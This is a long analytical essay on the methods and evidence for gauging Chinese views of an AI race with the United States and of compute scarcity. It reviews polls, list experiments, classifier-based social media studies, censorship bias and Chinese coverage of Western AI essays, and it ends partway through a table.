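Some widely reported polls about China and AI provide almost no information about opinion in China. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults which country was more advanced in AI. Seth and Quaggin reported in the South China Morning Post in July that 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% thought they were level and 33% were unsure. The month before, Dahlkamp (2026) had reported in Politico, in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, on a poll by the British firm Public First, whose respondents were mostly outside China. In much of the world, respondents saw China overtaking the United States as the leading AI power.

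Both polls measure China's reputation, not Chinese confidence. Asking the same question inside China would show who respondents think is ahead, but would reveal little about how they view the rivalry.

### A compute survey that could be reused

The most useful survey on compute scarcity also left out China. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran it in 2022 among AI researchers in the United States. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) analyses the 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities. They all answered before the first chip controls and the release of ChatGPT.

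The survey's strength is that it asked people about their own projects. If their current project's budget doubled, about half would first spend the money on hiring people, and only a fifth on compute. The survey also asked how often, over the past two years, they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked compute, data or researchers. About 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Researchers who used a lot of compute worried more about getting enough of it, and people at frontier labs are presumably in that group.

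CSET inferred that restricting compute abroad might constrain some kinds of AI research more than others. That is plausible, but it rests on answers from people who could buy any chip they could afford. The best evidence would come from asking Chinese researchers the same questions, with a few changes. The survey would have to ask about more money and more chips separately, because a Chinese lab with twice the budget might still be unable to buy chips that suppliers are barred from selling. It should also ask whether compute was short because of price, American rules, Chinese rules or competition from another team in the same company. These questions also sound less political than "Do the export controls hurt you?", so people may answer them more frankly.

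### Would people say what they think?

Even a perfect sample of Chinese practitioners could give misleading answers, because people may tell the public or an interviewer something other than what they privately believe. This is called preference falsification. It is harder to detect than a refusal to answer, which leaves a visible gap in the data.

Corvino and Li worried that the students might not have given their real views. Strong support for government regulation and for cooperation with the United States is what Beijing would like to hear, and the students had to supply their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have made the promise of anonymity less convincing. But agreeing with the government doesn't prove that the students were hiding their views, since Americans also supported regulating AI in several polls without comparable pressure. Kafura and colleagues also mention self-censorship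 as a problem for their telephone poll, but note that other organisations' polls have found similar patterns.

It is hard to guess in which direction AI practitioners would distort their answers. Chinese officials call for both international cooperation on AI and self-reliance, so a cautious employee could safely favour either. A founder might play down rivalry with the United States to attract foreign customers, or play it up to win state funding.

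A list experiment lets researchers ask a sensitive question without learning any individual's answer. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees a few harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. The second group does the same with those statements plus the sensitive one. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should on average agree with the same number of harmless statements. The difference between their average counts therefore estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement.

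In an invented example, 1,000 Chinese AI engineers take part, 500 in each group. The four harmless statements might be "I went to a conference this year", "My team is hiring", "I have used an open-weight model at work" and "I have changed jobs since 2023". The sensitive one is "China must build AGI before the United States does". The first group reports agreeing with an average of 2.10 statements and the second with an average of 2.45. The difference is 0.35, so an estimated 35% agree with the sensitive statement.

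That figure is much less precise than an ordinary poll result. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points, so the true share could plausibly be from 23% to 47%. To reduce the margin to five points, the researchers would need about 3,100 people in each group, and it would be hard to recruit that many people who build frontier models.

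If the researchers put the sensitive statement directly to another 500 engineers and 20% agreed, the list estimate would be 15 points higher, with a margin of error of about 13 points on that difference. This would be reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that some engineers hide their agreement when asked directly. A list estimate below 20% would instead suggest that some people claim a patriotic view they don't hold.

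The method has weaknesses that a larger sample would not fix. Anyone who answers "five" reveals that they agree with the political statement, so the harmless statements must be chosen so that few people agree with all of them. Respondents might also count differently once they notice a political statement on the list. Careless answers push the estimate towards 50%, because people who pick a number at random average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. In the invented example, carelessness alone could explain the gap between 20% and 35% only if about half of the engineers answered at random.

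A list experiment can estimate how many people in a group privately agree with a statement, but not which people agree or why. It can't make up for a sample that leaves out the main labs, and it is little help with engineers who suspect their employer can see their screen. Because "AI race" has several meanings, each would need a separate statement and probably a separate sample of a thousand engineers.

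## Counting opinions on Zhihu, Weibo and other platforms

Social media posts are a possible substitute for the missing surveys, because Chinese users often post about AI unprompted. A team can collect posts from a platform, have a language model label each one, and report what share expresses a given opinion. A search found several such studies of Chinese attitudes to the United States and several more of reactions to DeepSeek, but none that labelled posts on Zhihu or Weibo for complaints about a lack of compute or for race framing (wording that presents AI as a contest between countries that one of them will win). The existing studies are still useful because anyone who counts race framing will probably use the same methods and run into the same errors.

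### Topic, sentiment and stance

The topic of a post is what it is about. Its sentiment is the feeling it expresses, which researchers usually record as positive, neutral or negative. Its stance is the position it takes on a particular claim. Topic and sentiment are easier for software to label, but they reveal little about stance, as these invented posts show:

| Invented post | Topic | Sentiment | Stance on "China is racing the United States to AGI" |
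|---|---|---|---|
| "DeepSeek is top of the App Store! Best New Year ever" | DeepSeek | Positive | None |
| "We have to build AGI before the Americans do, or we'll never catch up" | AI rivalry | Negative | Agrees |
| "The race is a story for American investors. DeepSeek just made a good model" | AI rivalry | Positive | Disagrees |
| "Nvidia's shares are crashing, hahaha" | Share prices | Positive | None |

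The first post is typical of the mood in early 2025. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek and Destiny* describes a wave of national pride over much more than AI, including the record-breaking animated film *Nezha 2* and the robots that performed at the televised Spring Festival gala. Someone who felt this pride might well have believed in a rivalry with the United States, but could post proudly about DeepSeek without mentioning it.

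The same problem arises with less contentious subjects. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed about a million Weibo and Twitter posts on chatbots and voice assistants. Chinese users were generally positive and tended to treat the products as entertainment. An American reading a headline about Chinese enthusiasm for AI could easily mistake that enthusiasm for confidence about the race.

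### From posts to a percentage

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations*, compared anti-American writing on Zhihu with that in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, from 2011 to 2022. They were not studying AI, but they describe their method in enough detail to follow every step.

They first chose which posts to look for. Zhihu sorts questions by topic tag, so they ranked the tags under "USA" by number of answers, dropped narrow ones such as "Disney" and "NFL", and kept "U.S. politics", "U.S. economy" and "U.S. society". They also listed words for the United States, because searching for its ordinary name alone would have missed posts that used only a nickname. Zhihu users have many of these, including "the lighthouse country", which is usually sarcastic.

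Choosing search terms would be harder for a study of the AI race. Searching only for 竞赛 (race) would miss people who write 竞争 (competition), but adding 竞争 would bring in many posts about price wars. Terms for compute are no easier to choose, because Chinese engineers often call AI chips 卡 ("cards"), which is also the everyday word for lagging. A search for it would turn up thousands of complaints about slow chatbots.

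In December 2022 Zhang and Zhou downloaded 215,708 Zhihu answers. Because a single answer can be an essay covering several subjects, they kept only the three sentences before and after each mention of the United States, which left 171,807 text segments. Many of these mentioned the country only in passing, so they used a first classifier, trained to recognise segments that were about the United States, to reduce the number to 150,996.

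Before training any classifier, the two researchers separately labelled the same 529 segments by hand, using written rules. They labelled a segment negative if it disapproved of American values, institutions or practices, or if the writer supported a politician because they believed he would damage the United States, even if the wording was full of praise. A study of race framing would need rules at least this exact to decide, for example, whether "China has caught up" counts.

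They then checked how often their labels agreed. Simple percentages are misleading here, because two people will often agree by luck, especially when one label is rare. Suppose that two labellers each mark 10% of posts as race framing, choosing at random. They will still agree on 82% of the posts, mostly because both have left them unmarked. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance:

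α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In this invented case, chance alone produces 18% disagreement. Two careful labellers who disagreed on 6% of the posts would have an alpha of about 1 − 6/18, or 0.67, which is mediocre despite their 94% agreement. Zhang and Zhou reached 0.96 on whether a segment was about the United States and 0.92 on its sentiment. Both figures are very high, but two people can also agree this closely by applying a bad rule in the same way.

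Zhang and Zhou then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, continuing its training on the hand-labelled examples, and used it to label the rest. This model did most of the labelling and was right on 72% of the Zhihu segments, whereas the two human labellers had almost always agreed with each other. For the 3,548 People's Daily articles, Zhang and Zhou gave GPT-4o the labelling rules in a prompt, without examples. It was right 79% of the time when checked against 89 articles they had labelled themselves.

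The last step is to add up the labels. The classifier marked 76,116 Zhihu segments as negative, about half of the segments about the United States. Zhang and Zhou also averaged the scores within each answer, so that an answer mentioning America ten times did not count ten times.

### What the studies found

Zhang and Zhou found that Zhihu users and People's Daily both became more negative about the United States over the period, but blamed different things. People's Daily adopted Western liberals' criticisms of American society and attributed the problems to American democracy, while Zhihu users more often blamed liberal elites and capitalism. The users shared the government's hostility but not its reasons, so their posts were not simply an echo of the official line. The largest topic on both was American identity politics, so negative posts about the United States don't necessarily express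 a view about AI.

*Cross-Platform Short-Video Diplomacy* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares what Chinese and American users write under short videos. It uses comments collected from Douyin and TikTok in late summer 2024, under videos found with search terms such as "Chinese Society" and "American Life". After cleaning, the dataset had 338,209 comments on 4,040 videos. About 46% of the Douyin comments were negative about the United States and 11% positive. On TikTok, 11% of American users' comments were negative about China and 42% positive.

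Wei and colleagues also sorted the comments into 21 themes, one of which was "Technological Competition and Cooperation". Their examples are mostly about phones. One user writes that Huawei's phones are "far ahead", a catchphrase that Chinese people use both sincerely and to joke about Huawei's advertising. Another would give up the iPhone if it stopped supporting WeChat. It is hard to tell from one line whether the first comment shows pride, irony or a belief in national rivalry, especially for a classifier.

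Studies of DeepSeek are more relevant to the AI race. One team collected 253,280 texts from Weibo between 20 January and 1 February 2025, the 13 days after the release of R1, by searching for the company's name in English and Chinese and the phrase 国产大模型 ("domestic large model"). The team sometimes calls the items "texts" and sometimes "interactions". Its chart of daily posts peaks at a little over 4,000, so most of the items were probably comments or reposts.

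The team used a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar wording. The researchers named the six resulting groups technological competition, technological breakthrough, user feedback, financial markets, social influence and information security. The most common words in the competition group included "model", "open-source", "United States" and "China". The keywords for social influence included "China-US competition" and "Silicon Valley hegemony". People were clearly discussing rivalry when DeepSeek became famous. But because the model groups texts by wording, a user who wrote that competing with the United States didn't matter could fall into the same group as one who wanted China to win.

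*Public attitudes toward DeepSeek on Chinese social media* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period on Weibo and also measures sentiment. The results given here come from a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services. The team collected 86,008 posts, kept 59,679 after cleaning, and labelled 10,000 by hand to fine-tune a classifier, which was right 82% of the time. About 46% of the posts were positive about DeepSeek, 40% neutral and 14% negative. The nine themes included technological self-reliance and China-US rivalry. People's concerns included dependence on hardware, which is the closest any of these studies comes to compute scarcity.

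The two Weibo studies differ on when interest peaked and how high. Lin and colleagues counted 2,309 posts on 27 January, while the other team counted more than 4,000 on 28 January. Different search terms and cleaning rules could easily explain this. Since the counts differ by a factor of nearly two for posts about a named company, they will probably differ more for a vaguer category such as race framing.

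Chinese researchers have made a similar comparison across platforms. *中美社交媒体关于DeepSeek的讨论主题识别与对比* (2025) ("Topics in Chinese and American social media discussion of DeepSeek") applied a topic model to Weibo and X, and found that users differed in how they discussed technical progress, applications, policy and ethical risks. It also identifies only the topics of discussion and does not count users' opinions.

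### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

A classifier misses some posts that contain race framing and flags some that don't. Its sensitivity is the share of race-framing posts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other posts that it doesn't flag. A team can estimate both by comparing the classifier's labels with human labels on a random sample of posts, then use these estimates to correct the total.

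In an invented example, a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags 12% of posts as race framing. If the true share is *p*, the flagged posts consist of 80% of the real cases plus 5% of everything else:

0.12 = 0.80 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Of 10,000 posts, about 933 would contain race framing. The classifier would correctly flag 747 of them and wrongly flag another 453, so more than a third of the 1,200 flagged posts would be mistakes. Before quoting any flagged posts, a researcher would have to read them to check that they contain race framing.

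When an opinion is rare, the corrected share depends heavily on the specificity. If the team had estimated specificity from only 200 posts without race framing, its true value could plausibly be between 92% and 98%, which would put the corrected share between 5.6% and 12.8%. With 2,000 such posts, the corrected share would be between roughly 8% and 10.5%. Both ranges for the corrected share would be wider if they included uncertainty about the sensitivity.

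The correction also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on new posts as it was on the test sample. If it was trained on posts from January 2025, those posts may not include the names of the models and chip rules that people argue about in late 2026. The team would need to hand-label new posts from each platform and period, because otherwise a drop in the classifier's accuracy could look like a rise in race framing.

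In the Douyin study, Wei and colleagues tested several models and settings on the same 1,000 randomly chosen Chinese comments, which people had also labelled. The human labellers judged 40.1% of the comments negative about the United States, while the models' figures ranged from 34.7% to 50.1%, depending on the model and settings. Without a special prompt, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus also failed to label 1.5% of the Chinese comments, which the researchers recorded as "censored". The skipped comments are unlikely to be a random selection, so leaving them out could bias a study of Chinese opinion.

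Accuracy on single posts is a poor guide to whether the total is right. The researchers chose the most accurate option, GPT-4o mini with an improved prompt, which labelled 88.4% of the Chinese comments correctly. But it labelled 45.6% of the test comments negative, over five points too many. It labelled almost exactly the same share negative in the full set of 211,090 Douyin comments, so the true figure is probably closer to 40% than to the published 46%. A fine-tuned version of the same model labelled only 76.3% of comments correctly, but its estimate of the negative share, 40.3%, was almost exactly right because its mistakes in the two directions cancelled out.

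The hand labels alone would have given a better estimate of a single national percentage. A thousand random comments labeled by hand give 40%, with a margin of error of about three points, without relying on a classifier. Classifiers are useful when researchers want to compare small groups or follow opinion week by week, which takes more posts than people can label by hand. Wei and colleagues compared provinces, where the negative share ranged from 42% in Shaanxi to 51% in Hunan. The classifier's overcount was more than half of that nine-point difference.

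### Deleted posts

Even a perfect classifier can't count posts that were deleted before the researchers collected their data. In the same invented example, suppose that censors or users had already deleted 40% of the race-framing posts and 10% of the others. The 933 race-framing posts in the sample would then be left from about 1,556, and the 9,067 others from about 10,074. Race-framing posts would have made up about 13.4% of the original 11,630 posts, compared with 9.3% of those that survived.

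If the deletion rates were reversed, the original share would have been about 6.4%. Equal rates would cause no bias, however high they were. So a researcher needs to know whether posts that frame AI as a race are deleted faster or slower than other posts, not just that Chinese platforms delete many posts.

Measured differences in removal rates between topics are smaller than in the example. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, whose figures Lantern summarises, followed more than 11 million posts on 1,382 Chinese sites in 2011. Censors removed 16% of posts on the least politically sensitive topics and 24% on the most sensitive. If they removed race framing at the higher rate and everything else at the lower, correcting for this would raise the share in the example from 9.3% to 10.2%. But the figures are 15 years old, and more recent work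 on Weibo suggests that censorship there has increased.

Nobody has established which way deletions would bias a count of posts that frame AI as a race. Censors might leave patriotic posts alone and remove those that call China backward. A writer in ThePrint, an Indian news site, asserts that Chinese platforms censor discussion of DeepSeek's limitations, which would make the surviving posts look too confident. Censors might also remove angry nationalist posts when Beijing wants a quiet summit with Washington, so a study that covers several years could include periods with opposite biases. *Selective Censorship on Rightists and Leftists?* followed Weibo for a month and found that censors treated the two political camps differently.

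The remedy is to collect posts quickly and check later which have disappeared. Researchers who tracked Weibo closely found that nearly 90% of deletions happened within a day of posting, and nearly 30% within five to 30 minutes. The team that followed DeepSeek's release collected new posts every four hours, so it would have caught many that censors later removed but missed those that lasted only minutes. Zhang and Zhou collected 12 years of Zhihu posts at the end of that period, too late to catch posts that had already been deleted, but they recovered some lost answers from a copy that Zhou had made in August 2020.

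Posts disappear because platforms censor them, users delete them, or nobody pays to keep old pages online. In 2012, researchers could distinguish censorship from deletion by users on Weibo because the error message read "Permission Denied" if the platform had removed the post and stated that the post did not exist if the user had deleted it. Even collecting posts quickly will not capture what a platform blocks before it appears or what a user decides not to write. Users also protect themselves by declaring loyalty before complaining. One Zhihu user began a criticism during the Shanghai lockdown of 2022 by professing support for socialism. A classifier could easily mistake such a declaration for the main point of the post.

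### Who is posting

Some posts are advertising or propaganda. Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, note that the state guides opinion through public intellectuals and hired commentators, popularly known as the "50 cent party" after their supposed fee per post. AI companies also have reasons to pay for favorable posts when they launch a model. To detect such posts, researchers can look for near-identical texts and for groups of accounts that appeared in the same week and post at the same hours. The DeepSeek team removed advertisements and duplicate posts from automated accounts.

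This will not catch a paid writer who words each post differently, and it can remove posts by ordinary people who copied a slogan because they liked it. It is more honest to report a range. If a team suspects that paid accounts wrote 3% of all posts in the invented example, the share of the remaining posts that use race framing is between 6.5% (if all the paid posts used it) and 9.6% (if none did).

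A vocal minority can distort the count without being paid. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 50 write 20 posts each about beating America and the other 950 write one post each about something else. Posts about beating America then make up 51% of the total, although only 5% of users wrote them. Counting each account once fixes this if few people run several accounts, but it still leaves out the many users who read and never post. Wei and colleagues cite earlier research in which men commented more than women, so commenters may not be representative of the platform's users.

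Selecting only popular answers skews the sample further. *The Comments of Chinese Zhihu Netizens on the U.S. Sanctions Against Huawei* examines answers to a question from 15 May 2020 about new American chip restrictions on the company. Its researchers kept only the 327 answers with more than ten likes and read each one. About 62% expressed strong hostility to American "hegemony", and 56% wanted China to retaliate against American companies. The cutoff may have excluded less popular technical answers, such as a chip engineer's explanation of which machines Huawei would need.

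This is also the closest that a study of Zhihu has come to recording opinion on chip restrictions among the people affected, since 56 of the 327 answers came from users who said they were connected with Huawei. One self-described employee called it a lifetime honour to serve the country and the company. That is national rivalry as defined here, but the discussion was about phones and telecoms equipment, and it took place more than two years before the first controls on AI chips. The percentages cover all 327 answers, so they don't show whether the Huawei group was angrier than everyone else.

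The hardest problem for this subject is telling who is a practitioner. Zhihu has a reputation as a site for technology workers and computer science students, but its users may not be a good sample of them. Mao and Shi-Kupfer classified the writers of 372 Zhihu posts about AI ethics, all from before the end of 2020. Only 16% of the posts were by people or organisations that claimed an industry background, and 14% were by academics. Another 65% were by the general public, but the researchers put anyone anonymous or unverified in this group. An engineer at a lab who posted under a nickname would have counted as a member of the public.

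On WeChat the proportions were almost reversed. Researchers in AI ethics and governance wrote 47% of the 395 articles in the study, the technology industry 18% and the general public 6%. The choice of platform alone could determine whether a team found "Chinese opinion on AI" to be that of professors or of hobbyists.

The DeepSeek study compares ordinary users with experts, but it does so in a computer simulation of Weibo. The team made about 85% of the simulated users ordinary people, 10% experts and 5% institutions, and set rules for how each type behaved. In the results, ordinary users were enthusiastic about DeepSeek as a national achievement, while experts were calmer and cared more about the technology. The team based the rules partly on real posts, sorted by type of account, but the rules also gave experts more balanced emotions, so the simulated experts' calm is hardly evidence about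 engineers at DeepSeek.

A better approach would start with the names that Chinese labs often list on their technical reports. A team could search for public accounts under those names and read everything these people had posted about the United States, AGI and chips. With a few hundred accounts, the team could label the posts by hand instead of using a classifier. The sample would leave out engineers who post anonymously, who are the most likely to write what they would not tell an interviewer. It might also lose more posts to deletion than most samples would. A study of 14,000 censored Weibo posts from 2021 found that censors removed posts by verified users more often than posts by unverified ones.

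## Close readings of Chinese media, wikis and journals

Software that labels thousands of posts often misses jokes and can't notice what a writer has left out, but a person who reads a few dozen texts slowly can catch both. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a 2025 study by two pseudonymous writers, jeanne_ and eeeee, has good examples from Chinese retellings of *AI 2027*. In that American scenario from April 2025, the United States and China race to build superintelligence. One blogger, Liu Pangpang, kept a line about China "fully" waking up to AI in mid-2026, then asked with a smiley whether it hadn't woken up already. Another, Liu Wei, wrote about the scenario's Chinese spies but called China 东大 ("East Big"), which a search for the country's ordinary name would miss.

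Close reading also helps identify language about enemies that doesn't refer to the United States. Mao and Shi-Kupfer quote a Zhihu user who advises people to learn some programming because, as Sun Tzu wrote, those who know themselves and their enemy never lose a battle. The user means AI when referring to the enemy.

Close reading can't show how common a view is, because it covers only a few dozen texts. The researcher also chooses which texts to read and which sentences to quote, and in five of the seven studies discussed here, only one person read the texts.

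### Where the United States is the rival

Writers on military AI express the strongest sense of a race. For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), Jinghan Zeng read all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that have both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in the title. The authors were mainly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined.

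Interest grew quickly in 2015 and 2016, after the Pentagon announced a plan to keep its military lead through new technology and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion Go player. Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese army's National Defence University argued in 2016 that an army that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because a war might leave it no time to do so. With earlier technologies, he argued, an army could catch up in machinery by buying newer equipment, and in information technology by working at it for long enough.

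Hu's argument resembles the case for being first to AGI, since in both, a country that starts late may never catch up, but Hu's reason is war rather than self-improving software. Most of the 140 articles treat the United States as a standard to measure China against, a model to copy and a likely opponent. Jinghan Zeng found that the writers cared more about narrowing the gap with the United States than about overtaking it, even though many people in Washington were saying China was already ahead.

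This group's view is unsurprising, since people who write about military AI mostly believe in it and naturally study the strongest army. A few were more cautious. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that adopting AI on the basis of vague hopes could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The articles are all public, so they do not include secret plans, and they stop around the release of ChatGPT. In a follow-up, *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), Jinghan Zeng reports that the chatbot's success caused new anxiety in China about losing ground. In June 2026, Qi's *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* still described AI as a key factor in the military balance for both countries. These writers are strategists, and few of them are likely to build commercial language models.

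The Communist Party's media write about rivalry more delicately. In *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other*, Lupano (2025) compared 27 commentaries from the Chinese website of People's Daily with 15 articles from its Italian edition, all from the two months or so after DeepSeek became famous. Lupano used software to find terms that were unusually common in the Chinese commentaries compared with ordinary Chinese web text, then read the passages containing them.

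The Chinese commentaries say little about DeepSeek's technology or its founder. They present the company as one of many successes that the Party's leadership made possible. They describe China as already a 大国 ("major country") that still has to become a 强国 ("strong country"). One commentary denies that China is competing for "so-called 'global scientific and technological dominance'". Others contrast China's generosity in sharing its models with the American "small yard, high walls" policy of tightly guarding a few key technologies. The writers treat the US as a national rival but deny that there is a race to win. None of the passages that Lupano quotes is about AGI.

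Lupano found the Italian edition more combative. It reported, for example, that DeepSeek had shaken the "invincibility" of the American technology industry. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Italian edition had so few opinion pieces that Lupano added news reports. The "invincibility" line comes from a report on the fall in American technology shares, which would sound dramatic in most newspapers. Some of the Chinese commentaries were also responding to a different event, Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders on 17 February.

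The official line had changed little by the summer of 2026. David Bandurski of the China Media Project (2026) analysed the front page of People's Daily for 17 August, which ran two articles side by side. One promised Chinese readers beneficial, safe and fair AI, while the other promised to help poorer countries catch up and contrasted this with zero-sum thinking. The emphasis on safety may be fairly new. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found plenty of national pride and almost nothing about risk.

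People outside the official media were less restrained. ChinaTalk's essay on DeepSeek, by the writer and podcaster Afra, traces the term 国运 (*guoyun*, "national destiny"), which once referred to the fortunes of dynasties. Feng Ji, who created the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called DeepSeek an achievement on the level of national destiny. Zhou Hongyi, who chairs the internet company Qihoo 360, put DeepSeek in an "AI Avengers Team" against American dominance. Many other users asked DeepSeek to tell their fortunes.

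Afra connects this mood with the trauma of the pandemic and a long-standing wish for respect. The essay quotes Kevin Xu, who thinks Chinese engineers publish their code partly because they want Silicon Valley to use it, which they believe would prove that China can do more than copy. Seeking American engineers' approval is competition in a sense, but it is more like trying to catch up than racing to build AGI.

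The essay doesn't draw on a defined set of texts. Afra describes posts that kept appearing on a personal timeline, and a reader living in China commented that there was little sign of greater optimism there. Feng and Zhou don't speak for DeepSeek, and a widely shared reply attributed to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was fake. The reply appeared on the eve of the Lunar New Year and modestly described "stubborn fools" who use code as bricks and algorithms as steel to build bridges to the future. Three weeks later, one of the People's Daily commentaries that Lupano quotes described the young people behind Hangzhou's start-ups in almost the same words. The commentator probably borrowed them, perhaps without knowing their source, so a historian who found only the commentary could easily mistake an anonymous forger's idea of a Chinese engineer for the Party's.

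### Where the race hardly comes up

Despite its name, the Chinese wiki "Way to AGI" mostly teaches people to use AI tools or make money from them. It began in April 2023 and had received more than 2 million visitors by September 2025. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, found that only two of its hundreds of documents discuss AGI as a concept, both by the same author. Visitors can learn to build a chatbot without programming, and some members use the free pages to advertise private courses that cost up to 5,000 yuan (about $700).

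This community mostly uses "AGI" to mean a business opportunity and sees the United States mostly as a place to learn from. The wiki ranks 26 "AI leaders", seven of them from China, and only two of the 26 quotations chosen to represent them discuss AGI. By Qian's count, three of the 129 foreign sources the wiki recommends are explicitly about AGI, while many are about investment.

The members are hobbyists and people hoping for a new career, including former graphic designers and estate agents. None of the four beliefs about racing describes them well, since they are trying to earn a living from AI rather than beat anyone. Some rivalry does appear, since about a fifth of one of the two articles on AGI is about geopolitics. The wiki is also poor evidence about AI labs. The community claims to collaborate with Zhipu and Moonshot, but Qian suspects this means little more than event sponsorship.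 ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes some Chinese researchers who do aim to build human-level AI.

Rivalry is equally hard to find in the WeChat articles and Zhihu posts on AI ethics that Mao and Shi-Kupfer collected up to the end of 2020. The WeChat authors, many of them scholars, worried most about privacy, bias and who is responsible when an AI system fails. Zhihu users worried more about jobs and the future of humanity, and hardly mentioned military AI. About 59% of the WeChat articles cited American sources, alone or together with European ones. They drew on America for both ethical principles and cautionary examples, such as Amazon's recruiting software, which favoured men.

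We can infer very little from this silence. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", and someone who wanted China to beat the United States would have had little reason to use either phrase. They also recorded at most three hopes or concerns per text, so they could have left out a passing remark about rivalry. After a trial on 20 texts from each platform, they seem to have read one platform each, so some of the contrast between WeChat and Zhihu may come from differences in how the two of them judged the texts.

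### How the race drops out in the retelling

A better test is to look at how Chinese writers respond to a text about the race. jeanne_ and eeeee collected nine Chinese items on *AI 2027*, nearly all from the first few days after its release. Going by their descriptions, five mention the rivalry and four leave it out almost entirely.

The most prominent omission was in a summary of the timeline by AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers. It dropped every step that involved China, and both Sina Finance and the state-owned news site The Paper republished the article. A post on the site Juejin, which had 24 views after two weeks, was much more faithful. It included the race, the theft of an American model and even Taiwan, but its author called the scenario science fiction.

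The discussion on Zhihu was much franker, and about 155,000 people viewed it. Users argued about chip controls, and many objected to the scenario's portrayal of China as the villain. Some suspected that it was written to influence American policy, and a few wanted Beijing to take a harder line against the United States. These comments mostly express national rivalry, or at least anger at Americans who see China as an enemy. Some of the users may be engineers, but the study does not identify them.

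The four omissions may not have been made independently. Several items describe the report as 76 pages long, although it has 71, so their authors probably copied from one another or from the same source. One of these posts also leaves out China. Another omission may have nothing to do with politics. Someone uploaded only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with two of the scenario's authors. jeanne_ and eeeee treat the missing part, which covers the race with China, as a sign of censorship. But the cut also removed a section on whether superintelligence could transform science, which is hardly sensitive, so the uploader may simply have stopped there.

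In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) studied a larger group of 61 mainland sources, including WeChat accounts, financial news sites and Zhihu threads. They covered *AI 2027* and three other American essays: Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, on how states might deter one another from building superintelligence. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, usually in passing. The share was 60% among sources discussing *AI 2027*, close to the five out of nine in the earlier study, and 18% among those discussing Amodei's essay. Both studies include the AI Era article, so they are not fully independent.

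Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial site, translated almost all of Amodei's essay, including its general argument about authoritarian governments misusing AI, but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". These changes protect the Party and reveal little about whether the translators believed in a race. Few retellings of the essay mention competition, perhaps because writers found it hard to discuss the rivalry without repeating what Amodei says about the Party.

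Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, and thinks it may influence officials and employees of Chinese labs. That description is partly a matter of interpretation, because Duff also found that 85% of the sources took no position on the essay they described, and a journalist can summarise an essay without sympathising with it. Alex Colville of the China Media Project has warned that Western researchers sometimes imagine more agreement with China on AI safety than there is. The coverage could plausibly influence officials and lab employees, but a view count doesn't show who the readers were.

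### What silence can show

Chinese official media can stop mentioning a policy that is still in force, as they did in 2018 with "Made in China 2025", a plan to build up ten advanced industries. People's Daily and the state news agency Xinhua published more than 1,400 articles mentioning the plan between 2015 and 2017. Chen found in *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?* that the coverage almost stopped on 17 May 2018, during a trade dispute with the United States. Only about 40 articles mentioned the plan over the following year. But the phrase "core technology" became more common, and on 28 May Xi gave a speech that included the plan's main ideas without naming it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Facing US blowback, Beijing softens ‘Made in China 2025’ message* (2018). A directive leaked in June confirmed that the Party's propaganda department had told the media not to mention the plan.

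No similar order about the AI race has come to light. One may still exist, because officials sometimes give such orders orally, and some apply only to one region or sector, as China Digital Times' *Minitrue Diary, February 27, 2020* explains. But hostility to the United States is not forbidden. The Wilson Center's *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* analysed 1,776 People's Daily editorials about America from 2004 to 2023 and found that they had become more aggressive since about 2018. Some publications can also use the word "race". In May 2026 a Chinese business publication ran an English commentary headlined *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race*.

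Silence about the race in a particular text could come from an order, from a cautious writer or editor, or from lack of interest. Each would leave different traces:

| Reason for the silence | What would support it | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| An order from the authorities | Many outlets stop on the same day; a directive leaks; the original essay is blocked | People in China can open all four essays, and outlets differ in what they omit |
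| Caution by writers or editors | Euphemisms; cuts limited to passages about the Party; franker versions on small sites than on large ones | Examples of all three, but only a few of each |
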